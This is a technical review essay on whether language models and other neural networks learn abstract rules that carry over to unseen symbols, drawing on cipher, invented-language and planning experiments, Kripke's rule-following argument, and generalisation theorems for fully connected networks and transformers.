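A model that follows a rule for reversing a list should be equally accurate whether or not the result makes sense. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable English sentence and 53% of the time when it was improbable. On a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, its accuracy was 51% for probable answers and 13% for improbable ones. They attribute these gaps to pretraining, which trains a model to predict likely text.

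GPT-4's errors often read better than the correct answers. When asked to decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with every letter shifted by 12 places, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, a shift that is over 100 times more common on the internet.

The frequency of the task therefore matters as well as the probability of the answer. Both complicate tests with new symbols, because a scrambled alphabet makes the task rarer and the correct answer less probable. A model could do worse on such a test even if the new symbols themselves caused no particular difficulty. Tokens also complicate cipher tests, because a model may read several enciphered letters as one token and have to work out the spelling before it can shift the letters. The letter-string problems avoided this by putting spaces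 between the letters.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with a preview version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Rare tasks were no longer much harder for the model than common ones. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. A difference between common and rare tasks reappeared only when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for instance by having o1 sort words that all began with the same letter.

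Training o1 to reason made its behaviour more rule-like, but its accuracy still depended heavily on the probability of the answer. On the shift cipher, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model also tended to write more reasoning tokens before giving an improbable answer.

### Ciphers that separate learning from recall

A model that does well on a prompt with examples may have learned the task from them, or may only have recognised a task it already knew. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the learning separately. They took standard tasks, such as judging whether a product review is positive, and replaced many of the words with other words. In one version, each word always got the same replacement, so "love" might become "today" every time. In the other, each occurrence got its own random replacement,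 so there was no rule to learn. Both versions replaced the same set of words, so any difference in accuracy should come from learning the substitutions.

With 20 example reviews in the prompt, Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model scored 72.3% on the consistent version and 64.7% on the inconsistent one. With 50 examples, it scored 82.6% and 72.5%. With 20 examples, models scored higher on the consistent version in 13 of 16 combinations of four models and four tasks, by at most 9.5 points. The gap was no larger for a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

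This is good evidence that the models learned something from the prompt, but weaker evidence that they deciphered the words. If "today" keeps appearing in positive reviews, a model can learn to associate it with a positive label without connecting it to "love". Fang and colleagues also looked for the original words in the models' internal activations and found only weak signs of them.

Undoing a cipher without knowing the original language is much harder. In *Rashid* (2026), researchers enciphered texts by replacing each letter with another, then asked GPT-5.1 to identify the language, decipher the text and translate it. GPT-5.1 failed. For example, it misidentified texts in non-Latin scripts as English mapped onto other characters. The researchers wanted it to fail because they use the ciphers to create languages that a model can learn only from the prompt. The failure isn't evidence that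 GPT-5.1 can't apply a rule, since the prompt didn't include the substitutions.

### Invented languages

In most of these tests, the model sees at least one example of the rule being applied. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models only a description of an invented language. They were testing the claim, often called the "stochastic parrot" view, that language models merely recombine surface patterns from their training text. They chose rules whose correct results look very unlike ordinary text.

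The models were GPT-4o, OLMo-2, a Llama-3 model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and Qwen3 with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. None was among the strongest models by 2026. Each model produced 50 answers for every rule.

The first set of rules used pairs of letters that are rare in English. One prompt listed these pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, while another described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In the typical story from GPT-4o, OLMo or Qwen with thinking, the rare pairs made up 57% to 71% of all letter pairs when the prompt asked for the new language and about 2% or less when it asked for English. Both prompts contained the rare pairs, so copying from the prompt doesn't explain the difference. Llama used hardly any rare pairs under either instruction.

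In the second set, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb in a text and mark the added verb with the ending "-qw". All the models produced some of these pairs. When the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, the verbs in each pair were less similar.

In the third set, models had to translate between two invented systems while satisfying about 15 requirements at once. The endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" mark the past, present and future in the first system, but the future, past and present in the second. Copying the endings gets every tense wrong, so a model has to treat each ending as a symbol whose role depends on the system. All the models' answers were closer to the correct answer than random strings were, but that is a low standard because correct answers share many characters with the prompt.

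A harder version removed that overlap by using mainly numbers and punctuation. Zimmerman and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing its short sequences of characters with those in the correct answer. The median score was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with thinking occasionally matched an answer key exactly.

The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers, to see whether the rules could have been in the training data. They found only one, a phrase about word boundaries, in a few unrelated passages. They also tested whether simple word statistics from these collections would predict the right continuation of a translation prompt. In 12 variations, the statistics predicted a token from the correct answer only once, and in the wrong place.

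These checks make memorisation unlikely, but they are least conclusive for the models that did best, GPT-4o and Qwen, because their training data are not public. The collections do include the training data of OLMo, but OLMo failed the hardest task. Still, surface patterns alone can't easily explain an exact match on a translation with so many unusual requirements. The results support the claim that some models can sometimes follow an unfamiliar rule, but not that they do so reliably, since Zimmerman and colleagues mostly counted movement in the right direction as success.

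New problems are a stronger safeguard against memorisation. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems of that year's International Linguistics Olympiad, which were previously unpublished. Members of the official jury graded selected systems by the criteria used for human contestants. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal.

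The problems covered languages such as Komnzo and Iquito. To solve one, a model has to discover the rules from a few examples and apply them to words it probably hasn't seen before. Some of the leading models may have known a little about the languages, but Sánchez and colleagues found that this didn't help significantly. Not every system has succeeded. o1 had scored zero on the Maonan puzzle, and when the jury graded two small systems built to run on a single modest graphics processor, both scored in the range of the bottom 5% of contestants.

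### Planning with meaningless names

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides the clearest recent comparison between familiar and arbitrary symbols. A planning problem lists the available actions, the starting situation and a goal, and the solver has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The action "drive", for instance, moves a truck from one city to a connected city. Its definition has placeholders for the truck and the two cities, and a model has to bind each one to a particular object to use the action.

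Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new problems in eight domains, then made a second version in which random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations. The models couldn't use other software, and a separate program checked every plan.

| Solver | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
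| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a category of the 2023 planning competition, works the same way whatever its symbols are called, so renaming them does not affect it. When meaningful names were removed, GPT-4.1 solved no problems and GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer than it had with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer and nearly matched Scorpion Maidu.

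Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the underlying problem despite the random strings. It identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, from the structure of the rules. It also recognised three other domains, so it may have recalled strategies for all four from its training. But such recall can't explain much of its success, because it lost seven problems both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 solved to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134). The proportional loss was slightly smaller in the domains it didn't recognise.

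Missing meanings may not explain all of the remaining loss. A random string usually takes more tokens than an English word, which lengthens both the problem and the plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning for the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000 tokens.

No one seems to have repeated the scrambled-alphabet test with models of this generation, so the 2024 scores may not reflect what current models can do. The planning results also give indirect evidence about copying, because the checking program rejects any plan that doesn't exactly reproduce the random names of its actions and objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the names correctly in 231 plans. The planning problems don't measure the separate skill of reversing long lists of arbitrary tokens.

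## What success on new symbols can and cannot prove

Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans with random names and T5's copying of held-out letters both seem to come from a general rule, but Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues argue that test scores alone can't show that a model contains one.

### The missing premise

They reconstruct the usual reasoning like this:

1. A rule describes the task.
2. The model succeeds at the task.
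3. The model would fail at the task if it did not contain the rule.
4. Therefore, the model contains the rule.

The conclusion depends on the third step, because the model might have succeeded without using the rule. Researchers usually assume this step. To test it, they would need to know how well a system without the rule could do, and they rarely have that baseline.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues connect the mistake to two senses of "know". Someone can know how to ride a bicycle without knowing any facts about balance. Similarly, the claim that BERT has logical knowledge may mean either just that it does well on logic problems or that it contains rules of logic. A high score directly supports the first claim but supports the second only with the extra premise.

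The same inference appears in research on animals and infants. Bees can learn to tell "same" from "different" after a small number of trials, and newborns are sensitive to repetition. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) points out that if success implies symbols, both bees and newborns must have symbols. The inference then becomes circular and can't explain why preschool children struggle with some tasks of this kind.

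Some experiments do test the premise, though. A model that had only memorized its training cases would fail on new letters, so changing the letters tests the premise against only that alternative. The vocabulary flip tests it against the letter shortcut, and Kim and colleagues' invented words test it against earlier exposure to the words. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues worry that another non-symbolic explanation will always be available, and they see no simple fix. They recommend comparing many similar tasks that differ in small ways to see where performance changes.

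### Is comparing embeddings a rival to a rule?

Their own candidate for a non-symbolic explanation is the one they suggested for T5, that a model detects identical letters by comparing their embeddings. Suppose the letter a has the embedding (1, 0) and b has (0, 1). One way to compare two vectors is to multiply their matching components and add the results, which gives the dot product:

- a with a: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
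- b with b: 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1
- a with b: 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

A network could learn from these letters to answer "same" when the result is 1. If a new letter c has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), comparing c with itself gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, while comparing it with a gives 0.6 and with b gives 0.8. The network gets all three right without having trained on c.

This does not seem to count against an abstract rule. A computer that stores one symbol as 10 and another as 01 also checks whether two symbols match by comparing their bits, and we would still say it has a general test for equality. The comparison does not refer to any particular letter, which is what Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues require of an abstract rule, so it looks more like a way of implementing the rule than an alternative to it.

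Similarity between the embeddings of different letters could also explain success on new letters. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues treat both mechanisms as non-symbolic, but only embedding similarity depends on how much a new letter resembles the old ones.

Comparisons within a string can also support more complicated rules. For AAB, a model can record that the first two positions match each other and the third matches neither. The record for CCD is identical. Boix-Adserà and colleagues point out that renaming the symbols doesn't change this record, so anything a model computes from the record alone will carry over to new symbols. *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (2024) reports signs of this in a trained two-layer transformer. In the first layer, the two As in AAB attended to each other, as did the two Bs in ABB, which would let the model reduce the strings to the patterns ααβ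 and αββ. The evidence is attention maps for a few examples, so it doesn't establish that the model's answers depended on those matches.

A network that compares embeddings can still make mistakes. If another letter has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), comparing it with c gives 0.96, and a network with a slightly loose threshold would treat the two as the same. A letter with the short embedding (0.3, 0.4) gives only 0.25 when compared with itself, so the network would treat it as different from itself. Errors concentrated on letters like these would be a sign that a model compares embeddings.

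The network also has to treat every component alike, which a dot product does automatically but an ordinary network layer may not. Geiger and colleagues found that networks could learn equality and apply it to new objects if each object had a random or pretrained vector. They could not if each object had its own input unit, as a and b do in the example above. In that case, the unit for a new object goes untrained, like the fourth digit in Marcus's binary numbers.

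Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long disagreed about how to describe cases like this. Eliminativists think the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind, while implementationalists think a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) defends an intermediate position called limitivism, which holds that networks approximate symbol systems without matching them exactly.

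McCoy and colleagues found that they could closely approximate the internal vectors of several language models with a formula that combines each word with its role, such as subject or object. They then trained a network to reconstruct sentences from the vectors of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For complex sentences, the network's accuracy was 71% with vectors from the model's middle layer, but 96% with the formula's approximations of them. They conclude that the original vectors contain a symbolic structure in an imprecise form, and that the formula makes it precise.

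Whether a mechanism is a rival to the equality rule or an implementation of it is therefore partly a matter of degree. A mechanism that compares most letters correctly but confuses a few similar ones implements the rule approximately. The practical question is how far a symbol can be from the training symbols before the approximation fails.

### Two criteria for "symbolic"

Part of the disagreement is about what "symbolic" means. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues reviewed seven uses of the word and rejected most of them. For example, discreteness doesn't make a system symbolic, because simple early neural networks could also be discrete, and symbolic computation doesn't require it, because it can be analogue.

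They settled on two criteria for calling a system symbolic. First, it has a memory that a separate processor reads and writes. In a Turing machine, the memory is the tape and the processor is the head that moves along it. Second, its rules don't refer to any particular input.

They connect the two with an argument about entanglement. If every part of a network holds a mixture of all its information, the network can't store a general rule separately from the details of the current input. They therefore think a genuinely abstract rule requires a separate memory. But they acknowledge that such a memory doesn't guarantee abstract rules, and that it isn't obvious why a system without one couldn't learn something abstract.

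A system can have memory without having general rules. A Turing machine, for example, might have a separate instruction for copying each letter and no general instruction for copying any letter. Neural networks with an external memory can have the same limitation. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews an experiment in which networks had to complete patterns such as ABA using 100 possible objects. Most of the networks did well when training included all the objects, but just one generalised well when trained on five objects and tested on the other 95. The Neural Turing Machine, which reads from and writes to an external memory, was among those that did not generalise well.

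The successful network, ESBN, also had an external memory, but this memory had two separate parts. One held the objects' vectors, and the other held the abstract information that the network used to choose its answer. The part of the network that learned the pattern received only information retrieved by comparing the objects' vectors with one another, not the vectors themselves. Webb and colleagues call this restriction a relational bottleneck.

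*On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) introduces CoRelNet, a network that learns abstract rules without a separate memory. CoRelNet computes how similar each pair of objects is and passes only these similarities to a small fully connected network. In one task, it was trained on one family of shapes to judge whether two rows followed the same pattern, then tested on two other families. It scored 97.7% and 94.8% on the new families, compared with 81.1% and 76.8% for ESBN and about 50% (chance) for a transformer.

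This restriction can hurt CoRelNet's performance. On a task that required judging separately whether two objects matched in colour and in shape, it scored 47.2%, while the transformer scored 89.1%. A single similarity score per pair probably can't show which of the two properties matches.

These networks suggest that a separate memory is less important for abstract rules than Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suppose. It does help to separate the identity of the objects from the part of the network that learns the pattern. ESBN and CoRelNet have this separation built in, whereas a standard transformer would have to learn it.

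### Kripke's problem and held-out accuracy

Even if a model contains an abstract rule, its answers may not reveal which one. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. In his example, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 now has to add 68 and 57. The answer seems to be 125, but everything the person has done so far also fits "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person's past use of "plus" shows that they meant addition and not quus.

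*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this argument to language models. Training data are a finite record of use, and a held-out test only adds more cases to it. If T5 copies the letters k to t correctly, it cannot have learned a rule that fails on those letters, but it may have learned one that copies every letter and turns every digit into a 5. The paper concludes that held-out accuracy is not enough to show that a model has learned the intended rule.

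Barman and colleagues consider several replies to the sceptic. One is that a trained model is disposed to answer in a certain way even in new cases. They respond that the sceptic can ask whether the disposition is for plus or for quus. Another is Kripke's own solution, that a community decides what counts as correct by correcting its members. They point out that a model is tested on a fixed set of questions, without a continuing practice of correction. They also accept that the practice settles only which answer is right, not what ability produces it.

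In experiments on arithmetic, where the correct rule is known, researchers fine-tuned models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones.

| Model | Longest training numbers | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
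| Qwen3-0.6B, with digit columns marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

In the last row, the model was given extra position information that marked which digits belonged in the same column. This made a large difference, even though it didn't include how to add or carry.

Barman and colleagues propose testing two abilities directly. The first is abstraction, which means replacing particular values with variables. In one problem, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. A model has to produce the formula (a − b − c)d, then apply it to a second problem about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. On 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they solved the second problem directly (91.6% and 90.2%). When they had to produce a formula from the first problem and apply it to the second, Qwen3-32B scored 86.9% and Qwen3-8B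 scored 72.0%.

The second ability is recursion, which means applying a rule repeatedly to its own output. The models received a rule for adding two numbers one column at a time and had to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct sums came with a correct series of steps.

In those 66 cases, the model got the right sum without correctly carrying out the rule in writing, so a correct sum is poor evidence that it followed that rule. It may still have used another general method of addition internally, since the steps a model writes need not match its internal computation.

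However, the experiments neither depend on Kripke's argument nor confirm it. The sceptic would raise the same doubt about a model that added correctly at every tested length. The doubt also applies to people and to the proposed tests, since 214 formulas are still a finite record. Because it applies equally to every learner, it can't be used to distinguish a model that has a rule from one that has a list.

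The failures could also have other causes. The tests use the same ten digits throughout, so they test longer numbers, not new symbols. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers may be harder to represent as well as harder to add. The models are also far from the strongest of 2026.

Marcus's networks copied the first three digits and always wrote 0 for the fourth, a rule much like Kripke's quus. Before trusting a high score, a researcher can ask which plausible wrong rules would also produce it, then choose test symbols on which those rules give wrong answers. Such tests can exclude the wrong rules that networks tend to learn, though not every possible one.

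### What the success of networks means for theories of the mind

The missing premise also matters for claims about people. Cognitive scientists have long treated people's ability to combine familiar ideas in new ways as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that this evidence is no longer sufficient, because neural networks now show similar abilities.

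They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. For a bird, one level uses aerodynamics to explain why flight is possible, and another explains how feathers, muscles and bones produce it. For a mind, the computational level describes the problem to be solved and its ideal solution, while the algorithmic level describes the processes and representations that approximate that solution.

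Griffiths and colleagues think that symbols still belong in explanations at the computational level. Networks show these abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems such as language, mathematics and computer code, so describing those systems helps explain what the networks do. But they argue that behaviour alone no longer supports the claim that people or machines use symbols at the algorithmic level. Better evidence would have to come from more diagnostic tasks and from studying how networks work internally.

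This argument applies Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues' reasoning to people, with the networks as the missing baseline. If a system without symbols can do what people do, then people's success doesn't prove that they use symbols. The argument works only if the networks lack symbols, and Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether that is true. The 2026 work on GPT-OSS suggests that the networks do contain symbols, at least approximately. Its first author, R. Thomas McCoy, is also one of Griffiths's coauthors.

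### Failure needs a premise too

A researcher can conclude from a low score that a model lacks a rule only by assuming that the model would have succeeded if it had the rule. The vocabulary flip and the original SCAN test don't support this assumption, because their training examples fit more than one rule.

In an example from Griffiths and colleagues, a learner is told that "1,2 -> 3" is valid. The learner might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, by continuing along the number line, or that "3,4 -> 3" is, because it looks more like the original. Both guesses are consistent with the example, and the choice between them depends on the learner's inductive bias. Training can change that bias without changing the architecture. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small tasks, each with its own training and test examples. The network should learn to sort new objects by shape if the correct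 answers always depend on shape, or by colour if they always depend on colour.

A model can also have a rule but make mistakes applying it. In the word-problem experiment by Barman and colleagues, Qwen3-32B produced the correct formula for 191 problems. It got 181 of the answers right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the most demanding ones. People also lose track of sentences with many nested clauses, and linguists usually attribute this to limited memory rather than to not knowing the grammar.

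McCoy and colleagues also describe the possibility that a network has a rule-like structure that covers only the symbols it trained on. They illustrate it with word2vec, an early system that learned one vector per word. Subtracting its vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding its vector for "woman" gave a result close to its vector for "queen". But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing in training would have made its vector fit the pattern. A failure on a new word would then show that the structure didn't extend to that word, though it could still exist for the words in the training text.

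### What could supply the premise

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that fully connected networks must fail a test on symbols they weren't trained on, however much training data they receive. If a transformer passes the same test, its success can't come from a method that those networks could have learned. Such a proof rules out many explanations at once, which further test scores can't do. But it applies only under its exact assumptions, including how the symbols are represented, and it doesn't show which of the remaining mechanisms the transformer uses.

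Researchers can test the premise in a particular model with causal interventions. They can disable the component that seems to carry the rule and see whether the model fails, or edit an internal vector and see whether the answer changes as the rule predicts. When McCoy and colleagues edited the roles and words represented in GPT-OSS, its output changed as they expected about 90% of the time. The remaining 10% may reflect imprecision in the model or mistakes in the researchers' description of its roles.

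Their formula also worked for many combinations of words and roles that they had left out when fitting it, but they had not withheld those combinations from the language model's training. To establish the premise for new symbols, researchers would have to intervene while a model processes symbols it did not see in training.

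## Proofs about which networks can handle unseen symbols

A proof can cover every network of some kind and every possible new symbol, as long as its assumptions hold, whereas an experiment tests only a few of each. Boix-Adserà and colleagues have proved results of this kind about labelling and copying symbols not seen in training.

### Template tasks

Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe each task with templates. A template is a string that can contain ordinary tokens and wildcards, which are placeholders written as Greek letters. A substitution replaces each wildcard with a token. Different wildcards must get different tokens, and no wildcard may get a token already in the template. The template ααβST therefore matches QQRST. It doesn't match QQQST, where α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, where β would be S.

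Each template has a label that every matching string should get. In the task of telling CC from CD, αα has the label +1 and αβ has −1. To generalise in the paper's sense, a network has to come close to the right label for every string that matches a template, whichever tokens the string contains.

Many familiar tasks have this form. Two templates, with wildcards for the variable names, can describe a short program that sets one variable to 1 and another to −1 and then prints one of them. Describing a puzzle where the solver has to find the symbol missing from a reordered row of three takes 144 templates. T5's palindrome task also has this form if the strings all have the same length. For strings of four letters, the patterns αααα and αββα get the label 1, and the other 13 get 0.

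### Why fully connected networks fail

In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The proof that such networks fail on unseen symbols uses an older argument about symmetry. Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, considered a learner that rates two-letter words. Words with two identical letters are good, all others are bad, and the training words never contain Y or Z. Swapping Y and Z whenever they appear as the second letter turns YY into YZ but leaves the training words unchanged. If nothing built into the learner makes it treat Y and Z differently, the swap can't affect what it learns, so it must give YY and YZ the same rating.

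In symbols, let L(D, w) be the rating of word w after training on the data D, and let σ be the exchange. The argument needs two conditions, that σ(D) = D and that L(σ(D), σ(w)) = L(D, w). It then follows that

L(D, YY) = L(σ(D), σ(YY)) = L(D, YZ).

A fully connected network meets the second condition, on average, if each letter in each position has its own input unit. The units for Y and Z in second position stay at zero during training, like the rightmost input unit in Marcus's binary numbers, so training never corrects their weights. Both sets of weights start as random draws from the same distribution, and they still share a distribution after training. A trained network is therefore as likely to rate YY above YZ as below it.

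Tupper and Shahriari checked this with networks of one, two and three hidden layers. They trained each network on the 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 mismatched ones, and averaged the ratings over 40 runs. AA scored close to 1. YY and ZZ scored about 0.3, no better than mismatched words with the same letters, and adding layers didn't help.

Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, extended the argument to training methods used in practice, including stochastic gradient descent and its popular variant Adam. They also showed that the result depends on how the input represents each letter. The proof covers encodings that give each letter its own unit, and more generally any that represent the letters as vectors at right angles to one another. If the letters' codes overlap, a new letter activates some of the units that the training letters used,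 and networks in their experiments then generalised partly. But for any encoding with enough dimensions, they could construct two vectors at right angles to all the training letters, and a network cannot tell a matching pair of these from a mismatched one.

They also state a version for recurrent networks, which apply the same input weights to both letters, but this version is false as stated. One network that satisfies the theorem's conditions multiplies both letters' vectors by the same random weights and outputs the dot product of the results. Its output for YY is the squared length of a vector, which is positive, while its output for YZ averages zero, so the network tells them apart. The error is in the last step of the proof, which swaps Y and Z in the second letter's weights but not in the first letter's, although they are the same weights. Recurrent networks may still fail in practice,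 but this theorem doesn't explain why. The counterexample also shows that fully connected networks lack a way to treat a letter identically wherever it appears.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues extend the result for fully connected networks from pairs of letters to every task whose templates consist only of wildcards and don't all have the same label. If two templates have different labels, the network's average answer is the same for unseen strings from both, so it must be wrong for at least one. Its expected squared error on that template is at least a quarter of the squared difference between the labels. For same and different, whose labels differ by 2, this minimum is ¼ × 2² = 1, which a network could achieve by always answering 0. Neither more training nor switching to Adam reduces this error.

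The theorem is about training. A large enough fully connected network can approximate any function, so with the right weights it could label CC and CD correctly, but training won't reliably find those weights. The theorem also assumes that the input consists only of separate units for each symbol, so it doesn't apply to CoRelNet, which passes the similarities between objects to a fully connected network. Other networks without attention have succeeded on new symbols in experiments from 2026.

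### How attention separates CC from CD

The positive theorem covers a transformer in which only the last set of weights is trained and the rest keep their random starting values. The network converts each string into a long list of numbers, called features, and training only changes how much each feature counts. The answer for a new string x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training strings, K(x, x₁), K(x, x₂) and so on. The function K, called a kernel, measures how alike two strings' features are. Two strings with the same similarity to each training string therefore get the same answer.

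If the training data are varied enough, most pairs of strings share no letters, so the important quantity is the similarity between such strings for each pair of templates. For the templates "same" and "different", these similarities form a 2×2 matrix, with AA and AB as the rows and CC and CD as the columns. The fully connected values below are scaled to 1, and the transformer values come from a simplified kernel used only for illustration.

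| | Fully connected: CC | Fully connected: CD | Transformer: CC | Transformer: CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| AB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

For a fully connected network, the similarity of two strings depends only on how many positions hold the same letter in both. Neither AA nor AB matches CC or CD in any position, so all four entries of the matrix are equal. Its rows are therefore identical, which makes the matrix singular, so no choice of weights for the columns can produce +1 for AA and −1 for AB.

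A transformer's kernel also depends on which positions within a string match each other. A grid with one row and one column per position records this, with 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The grid for AA and CC is 1 1 / 1 1, and the grid for AB and CD is 1 0 / 0 1. The simplified kernel in the table counts the entries where two grids agree. The determinant is now 4 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 12. Weighting the CC column by ½ and the CD column by −½ gives 4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1 for AA and 2 × ½ − 4 × ½ = −1 for AB. An unseen string such as EE has the same grid as AA, so it also gets +1.

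Attention with random weights can detect whether two letters match. In the theorem, each string ends with a fixed marker, and the network computes its answer from the marker's position, where attention is divided between the letters and the marker. Ignoring positional information, two copies of A always get the same attention score because they have the same vector, while A and B can get different ones. Suppose each distinct letter's score is +1 or −1 at random and the marker's score is 0. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the marker receives 37% of the attention on average if the letters match and 31% if they differ. A single attention head is unreliable because its scores depend on the particular letters, but the average over very many heads depends only on whether the letters match.

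Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the corresponding matrix is non-singular for any finite set of templates, as long as no string matches two of them. This holds for almost any setting of the network's fixed parameters, such as how sharply attention focuses on the highest scores.

### The theorem and its bound

Let x be any string that matches a template, f(x) the transformer's answer and y the template's correct label. With probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn), the theorem guarantees that

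|f(x) − y| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ).

n is the number of training examples, and δ is a small probability of failure that the reader can choose. The constants c and C depend on the templates, their labels, the network's settings and the amount of random noise in the training labels, but not on n or ρ. The first term comes from the label noise, which averages out as n grows.

The second term depends on ρ, the measure of data diversity. Each template and token has a probability that a training example from the template contains that token in place of a wildcard, and ρ is 1 divided by the largest of these probabilities. If the letters come evenly from an alphabet of 26, each letter appears in 1 in 26 examples of αα and 2 in 26 examples of αβ, so ρ is 13. With 1,000 equally common symbols, ρ is 500. But if A appears in half the examples of αβ, ρ can't exceed 2, however many other symbols there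 are.

Both n and ρ must grow without limit for the bound to approach zero. Even a billion examples made from the same 26 letters would not shrink the second term, and halving it takes four times the diversity. In the SCAN experiments, the variety of verbs also mattered more than the number of examples, although the theorem covers only labelling.

The bound also applies to the vocabulary flip, because the calculation of ρ considers each template separately. The templates can use entirely different symbols in training, and the bound still covers strings with the symbols exchanged. However, ρ is too small for the bound to guarantee much with only ten letters per class, as in the T5 experiments. If each class had thousands of symbols, each symbol would occur so rarely that the letter shortcut should lose its advantage, and this kind of transformer would have to learn the rule. A flip with a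 much larger vocabulary would be a good test of whether T5 behaves the same way.

### How close the assumptions are to real transformers

The theorem applies to a transformer with one layer, in the limit of infinite width. Training changes only the last set of weights, in infinitely small steps and with a penalty on large weights. The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is a cosine. Boix-Adserà and colleagues chose it for mathematical convenience and conjecture that most other functions would work. Real transformers have many layers, finite width and simpler activation functions, and training changes all their weights.

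In experiments, however, small ordinary transformers behaved as predicted. The researchers trained two-layer models with 16 attention heads per layer on several template tasks, then tested them on symbols absent from training. Error on the new symbols fell as the training set grew. When the researchers trained only the last layer, as in the theorem, the model still learned to generalise, but it needed more examples and more passes through them than when they trained all the weights. They don't know why training every weight helps, so the theory leaves out something that affects how efficiently the model learns.

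In these experiments, the training alphabet always had as many symbols as there were examples. The results therefore support the prediction that more varied data help, but they don't separate the effects of n and ρ. The theorem also can't be used to predict how many examples a task needs, because it gives no value for C. Boix-Adserà and colleagues acknowledge that the number of examples needed is very large for such simple tasks. Templates that were longer or contained more wildcards were generally harder to learn, while including ordinary tokens in a template made it easier.

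The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, also affected the results. If it was too high or too low, a model could fit its training data almost perfectly and still do badly on new symbols. A researcher who tried only one learning rate could easily conclude that the architecture couldn't learn the rule.

The theorem also assumes that the embeddings never change, so an unseen symbol has the same kind of random vector as a symbol from the training data. Ordinary training does change them, and *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) shows that the vectors of untrained tokens can become nearly identical. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a model in which this has happened.

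### Why copying an unseen symbol is harder

Copying can be written as a template α with the label α. A network trains on A → A, B → B and C → C, then has to output D when given D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyse a network that consists only of attention and uses the same vector as a token's embedding and unembedding. With a single input token, all the attention goes to that token, so the network multiplies the token's vector by a matrix M. It then scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the result. If e_A is the vector for A, then A's score when the input is A is e_A · M e_A.

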